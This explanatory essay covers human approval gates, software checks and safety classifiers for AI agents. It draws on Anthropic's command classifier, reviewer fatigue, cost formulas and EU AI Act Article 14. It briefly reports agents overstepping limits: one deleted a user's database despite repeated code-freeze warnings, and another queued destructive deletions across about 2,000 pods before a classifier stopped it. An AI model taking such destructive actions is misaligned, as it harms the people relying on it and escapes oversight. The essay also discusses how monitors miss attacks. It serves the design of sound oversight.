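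Interrupting has one advantage over an approval gate for timing. At the gate, the engineer decides before the agent acts, when she may not yet know about the sale. If she can interrupt, she can stop the agent when she hears about it. This works for a job that takes an hour, such as moving a database table by table. It doesn't help if a single command deletes the table in a second, or if she is away.

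### What the classifier receives

Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit them inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. For riskier actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves the explanations out so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. The officer who approved the Vincennes's request to fire was not shielded from the ship's explanations in this way.

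Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the project's current status before the agent runs certain destructive commands in git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes that the programmer hasn't yet recorded. It can destroy a day's work, but it does no harm if there are no such changes. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier now also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

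The git check is a check on timing, although Anthropic doesn't call it one. A command that was fine earlier in the day can be disastrous a few hours later, and software looks up the fact that determines which it is just before the command runs. Software could give a classifier a freeze calendar or the current number of orders in the same way.

There is some evidence that this kind of context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about its environment. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On another set of attacks, which Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. But these tests used deliberate attacks, so the improvement may not extend to ordinary commands run at the wrong time, such as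 a mistimed restart.

Because the classifier receives the user's messages, it would also have received Jason Lemkin's repeated warnings about a code freeze. Nobody has tested whether it would have blocked the deletion of his database. Its input wouldn't include a freeze that a colleague announced by email.

Anthropic still advises users to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice may be sound, even though the company's testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering a stream of prompts in somebody else's code, whereas an engineer might get three requests a day about her own servers and know that each could cause an outage. The experiment doesn't show how well she would do.

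The search experiments suggest that getting fewer requests won't help her much if nearly all of them are still harmless. If the classifier sends her only the restarts it flags as doubtful, a larger share of those she sees will be bad, and she should be more likely to notice the bad ones. But a restart that looks routine and happens during a sale would never reach her unless software had already checked for the sale.

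## How the cases compare and which agent actions people should approve

The seven cases differ in how predictable the surroundings were and how good a chance people had to learn, the two conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition. They also differ in how much time people had and how much of the situation they could see.

| Case | Validity | Feedback | Time available | View of the situation | Result |
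|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire commanders and neonatal nurses** | Fairly high | Good, on both kinds of mistake | Often under a minute for commanders, longer for nurses | On the spot | Noticed real danger early, but how often is unknown |
| **Fund managers selling stocks** | Very low | Slow, and mostly missing for stocks they sold | Days | Plenty of data | Did worse than random sales |
| **Air defence crews** | Fairly high | Mostly from exercises | One to seven minutes | Instruments and colleagues' reports | Shot down aircraft that posed no threat |
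| **Robotaxi assistants** | Very high for a school bus's signals | Unknown | Usually seconds | Remote | One clear error, and late answers in a power cut |
| **Change boards** | Mixed | Slow and partial | Days | Written summaries | No good evidence that they prevent failures |
| **Outsiders timing chat messages** | Moderate | Little | No pressure | The conversation so far | Missed everyone's acceptable window nearly half the time |
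| **Testers approving commands** | High for clearly dangerous commands | Little | Their own choice, in the middle of other work | The text of the command | Stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |

Kahneman and Klein count firefighting, medicine and warfare as predictable enough for skill to develop. The other validity entries, except the one for stocks, are rougher judgements about how clear the cues were.

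Only the commanders and nurses had readable cues, feedback on both kinds of mistake and a first-hand view. The commanders often had very little time, so time pressure alone doesn't prevent good judgement. The fund managers and change boards show that plenty of time doesn't guarantee it.

People can misjudge an action even when the cues are clear. A school bus with flashing lights is among the easiest traffic situations to read, and the testers could see in the text that a command was dangerous. The table has no column for attention, but lapses in it may explain both failures, as well as the fund managers' bad sales. Someone who regards a decision as a chore, or has just made fifty like it, can miss what she would otherwise notice.

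Seven cases can't show how much each condition matters, because the people who failed usually lacked several at once. The cases were also selected in different ways. Klein's team asked experts about difficult incidents they had handled, while investigators study a shootdown because it went wrong. Only the studies of fund managers, chat messages and coding agents measured how well people did over a whole set of decisions.

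The original claim depends on an engineer who knows about this morning's sale and has to answer a restart request while it is on. None of the seven cases tests such an engineer, so we don't know whether she would stop most mistimed restarts or only a few.

### When an approval gate is worth its cost

A company can still work out how good she would have to be. An approval gate pays for itself when

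p × d × L > review cost + cost of false rejections + cost of delay

Here p is the chance that the action is mistimed, d is the reviewer's detection rate, and L is the loss if a mistimed action goes ahead. The costs on the right are averages per request.

In an invented example, one restart request in 500 is mistimed (p = 0.2%), and a mistimed restart costs the shop $20,000 because it interrupts a big sale. Without an approval gate, the shop loses an average of $40 per request. With the gate, each review takes $1 of an engineer's time. She also refuses 5% of good restarts, and each of these refusals causes $30 of extra work. This adds about $1.50 per request, so the gate costs about $2.50 per request if waiting costs nothing.

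Requiring approval for restarts saves more than it costs if the reviewer stops more than 6.25% of mistimed ones. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewer stops mistimed restarts at that rate, approval saves $5.44 per request and costs $2.50. After 50 or more prompts, the testers' rate was 5%, at which approval would save only $2.00 per request, less than it costs.

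The same gate can therefore be worthwhile for the first few requests of the day and a waste of money by the fiftieth. If fatigue caused the testers' decline, every extra request also makes the reviewer worse at judging the others. A company that applies the formula to one action at a time misses this effect. Adding a gate as a precaution may make a team's existing gates less effective.

Checking everything is also unpleasant. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not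 record which one caught the most errors.

Delay can be the largest cost of requiring approval. If one server in 20 crashes before the engineer answers, and a crash costs $500, delay adds an average of $25 to the cost of each request. She would then have to stop 69% of mistimed restarts for requiring her approval to be worth the cost.

A software check that runs before the request reaches her also reduces the loss she can prevent. If the check catches 80% of mistimed restarts by looking up freezes and current orders, the average loss falls from $40 to $8 per request. To justify the original $2.50, she would have to stop 31% of the mistimed restarts that remain. The software had no record of the problem in these cases. Most reviewers would find them hard to catch, but one who happens to have heard about the sale would catch some of them easily.

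The answer depends heavily on guesses. If only one restart in 5,000 is mistimed, the gate saves 54 cents at a detection rate of 13.6%. Few companies could tell one in 500 from one in 5,000 without careful records. The formula is most useful for showing which guess matters and how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

### Who can tell whether the moment is right

A reviewer can catch a mistimed action only if she has access to the information that shows the timing is wrong. It therefore makes sense to sort actions by which people or systems have access to that information, as well as by how much damage the actions could do.

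| What makes the moment right or wrong | Who or what can judge it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| How a particular person will react | Someone who knows that person | Approval gate |
| A recorded fact, such as a freeze, budget or quota | Software | Check at the moment of execution |
| An emergency in which waiting does harm | People, if they think about it beforehand | Rule agreed in advance |
| Events nobody can predict, such as market prices | Nobody | Limits and small, reversible steps |

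Many real actions need more than one of these safeguards.

Whether **a server restart** is timely depends mostly on recorded facts. Software can look up freezes, open incidents and the current number of orders just before the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a short delay can invalidate an earlier check.

The company also needs a rule for emergencies. For example, it could decide in advance that if memory will run out within ten minutes, the agent may restart the servers even during a sale, one at a time so the others keep serving customers. Waymo similarly began revising its confirmation rules after the San Francisco power cut to suit the size of its current fleet, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

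The engineer then gets only the requests that neither the check nor the rule can settle, such as a restart when orders are high and memory is filling slowly. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress.

Over time, people could use the engineer's answers to build a formula that imitates her judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge the same case differently on different occasions, while a formula gives the same answer each time. A formula that imitated the engineer might also be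 more consistent than she is, but it could use only recorded facts.

**A client email** is better suited to human approval. Suppose an agent drafts an email telling a client about a price rise the day after the client's warehouse flooded. The account manager who spoke to the client that morning would know to wait, but a reviewer from another team would see only a polite, accurate email.

The group-chat study suggests that a fixed rule would work poorly here. Wang and colleagues found that the best moments for messages were spread evenly through the conversations, so "wait until the end" would have failed. Even within a group, one member's choice matched another's ideal turn only 40.6% of the time. After seeing the others' choices, people kept their original ideal turn 85% of the time. Timing preferences seem to vary from person to person, which is a reason to ask someone who knows the recipient.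 But no study in the table tested whether such a person judges timing accurately before the outcome is known.

The account manager doesn't need to approve every email. If a delivery is cancelled, the client needs to know immediately, and holding the message overnight for approval does more harm than sending it with a clumsy opening.

Whether **a payment** should go out depends on its due date, the balance, the budget and whether the company has already paid the invoice. Software can check all of these at the moment of payment. A human reviewer can help only if she knows something the records don't show, such as that the supplier delivered the wrong goods and nobody has logged the complaint.

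The reviewer on duty may well not be the person who knows about a problem with a payment. A company could instead hold large payments for a day and notify everyone who deals with the supplier, any of whom could cancel. That would stop a bad payment if any of them knew of the problem and spoke up, whereas an approval gate works only if the reviewer knows. Payments that are already late would need a different rule.

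A data deletion can be harmless or disastrous depending on when it runs. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of AI chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic presents this as a destructive operation rather than a question of timing, but the jobs were still running, and the same clean-up might have done little harm after they finished.

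Software can check whether any job is using the data and whether the latest backup is complete, but not whether a colleague will need the data for next month's audit. The data's owner should therefore confirm that it can be deleted. The strongest protection is to hide the data for 30 days before erasing it, so a colleague who finds it missing can still get it back.

**A trade** is the clearest case where a person's approval of the timing is worth little. If an agent wants to buy $100,000 of shares today, hardly anyone can tell whether they will be cheaper tomorrow. The fund managers' small advantage in buying came from long research, which a reviewer can't do in thirty seconds.

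She may still be able to judge whether the company should own these shares at all, and software can check whether the firm that issued them is about to announce its results. The company can also set a daily limit and split the purchase into ten parts. Splitting doesn't improve the timing on average, but if the agent has misread its instructions, someone who notices after the first purchase has a $10,000 mistake to deal with instead of a $100,000 one. Selling those shares again may still bring a loss.

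### Irreversible actions and the lack of practice

People most want an approval gate for irreversible actions, but reviewers get the least practice at judging them. If an engineer approves two permanent deletions a month and one in 50 is mistimed, she will see a mistimed one about every two years.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see this as an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to step in.

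A gate is still well worth its cost here under the cost rule, but it gives very little protection. If a mistimed deletion costs $500,000, the average loss without a gate is $10,000 per request. A reviewer who detects only 5% of mistimed deletions saves an average of $500 per request, enough to pay for several hours of her time. The other 95% still go ahead, so the company still loses an average of $9,500 per request.

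Making the deletion reversible reduces the average loss far more. If the company can restore the data within 30 days and a mistimed deletion then costs $5,000 in disruption, the average loss falls from $10,000 to $100. Anyone who wants to require approval for an irreversible action should first ask whether it could be made reversible. Some actions can't be, such as sending confidential documents to a client or deleting personal data by a legal deadline. For these, the quality of the reviewer matters a great deal, and there are several proposals for improving it.

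### Planted tests and drills

A company can give reviewers practice by planting fake requests among the real ones. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the company plants 12 mistimed deletions a year among the engineer's 24 real requests, she sees a bad one every month instead of every two years. She can also find out immediately whether she was right, which rarely happens with a real request.

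The best evidence for this comes from Wolfe's visual-search experiments, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but caused more false alarms. If the same holds for approval requests, the extra false alarms are worth accepting for permanent deletions, because a false alarm usually wastes a few hours while a miss can destroy the data. They might not be worth accepting for restarts, which generate hundreds of requests a week.

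Planted tests can also measure the detection rate, which ordinary records can't. If five engineers face 12 tests each and together stop 30 of the 60, their true rate probably lies between 38% and 62%, which is precise enough for the cost rule.

Testing whether reviewers notice bad timing is harder than testing whether they notice dangerous commands. A fake dangerous command can be sent at any time, but a fake mistimed request has to look ordinary and arrive when the timing really is bad, such as during a backup. The system must also block the action if the reviewer approves it. If the fakes have anything else in common, such as an unfamiliar file name, reviewers will learn to spot fakes instead of bad timing.

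Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed test as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on catching planted tests has a good reason to refuse anything doubtful.

Drills let people practise whole situations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying job without AI, so that they keep the knowledge they need to judge an agent's work. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect of such exercises. The content of a drill also matters. The Patriot crews trained without false alarms, which may have made them quicker to fire at a friendly aircraft. A drill for approving deletions should include requests that are fine, requests that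 are mistimed, and some that reviewers should ask a colleague about.

### Premortems

A premortem is a short exercise that Gary Klein devised for teams with a plan. The members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down all the reasons why. The facilitator then collects the reasons one person at a time, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein explain that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. The exercise also lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Kahneman and Klein recommend it but don't report whether teams that use it make better decisions.

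A premortem would take too long to do before every restart, but it suits the meeting in which a company decides what its agents may do without approval. If the engineers, the marketing manager and the finance team all imagine that a restart has ruined the year's biggest sale, somebody is likely to mention that marketing often announces sales at short notice. The company can then add a check that works even when the engineer is tired.

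### What the reviewer sees, and when

The evidence that better information helps is clearer for software than for people. Extra context helped Anthropic's classifier catch more attacks, although it missed about 2% of those it had caught without the context. But people who checked a web agent's answers accepted just as many wrong ones with an improved display, and the adviser on the Vincennes didn't look at the altitude on his own screen.

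A screen full of graphs is therefore unlikely to be enough. A designer could show only the one or two facts that matter most for timing, such as the current number of orders, and require the engineer to type that number before approving. That would at least make her look at it, though it would be tedious if she had to do it all day.

Research on anchoring gives another reason to ask for the engineer's opinion before she sees the agent's proposal. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give a much higher estimate of the price than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. People influenced in this way confidently deny it. An agent's proposal could influence a reviewer in the same way, although making a yes-or-no decision differs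 from estimating a price.

The screen might first show the question, "Is there any reason not to interrupt the checkout in the next ten minutes?" The engineer would have to think about the shop before reading a persuasive account of the memory problem. Her answer would also record what she knew at the time, which anyone checking the approval later would need to know. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this approach but acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

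If the extra question raises the cost of a restart review from $1 to $3, the break-even detection rate rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. A company may reasonably ask the question before a permanent deletion but not before a restart.

### Keeping a person accountable

Some companies will want a person to approve an action even if she rarely catches a mistake, because someone should be accountable for what the agent does. Faas and colleagues cite accountability as an ethical reason for human oversight. A customer who loses data can ask a named person for an explanation, and a manager who has to approve an action under her own name may think harder about whether to let an agent do it.

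This is a serious argument, but it supports an approval gate only if the reviewer can make a real decision. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write that an effective overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three conditions are also enough to make her morally responsible. They count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control, and give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles who is so bored that she can't keep her mind from wandering.

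By this standard, an engineer who had no way of knowing about the sale is not responsible for the restart that interrupted it. It would be unfair for the company to blame her because her name is in the log. Blaming her may also protect the people who could have prevented the problem, such as the manager who let the agent restart servers during the day without giving it access to the sales calendar.

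That manager is usually the better person to hold accountable. She had weeks to decide what the agent could do alone and could consult other departments, and she can change the rules after a failure. A company can publish her name and require her to review the agent's record every month without asking her to approve any restarts.

The cost rule doesn't account for everything that matters in decisions about people's lives. If an agent drafts a letter dismissing an employee, the employer arguably owes that employee a decision by a human being, even if software would make fewer mistakes. To meet that obligation, someone has to consider the case, so a manager who clicks "Approve" on forty letters in a row hasn't met it.

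### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that restarts an online shop's servers would normally fall outside this class.

The law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Oversight measures should be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

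The requirement of a safe state matters most for timing. A stop button would probably not meet it if pressing the button left a car in front of an ambulance or a payment run half finished. A company therefore has to think about an agent's fallback state before anyone needs the button.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

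The article sets no minimum detection rate. It requires companies to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve her fiftieth request without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues object that official frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

The law doesn't rely on overseers alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

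These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
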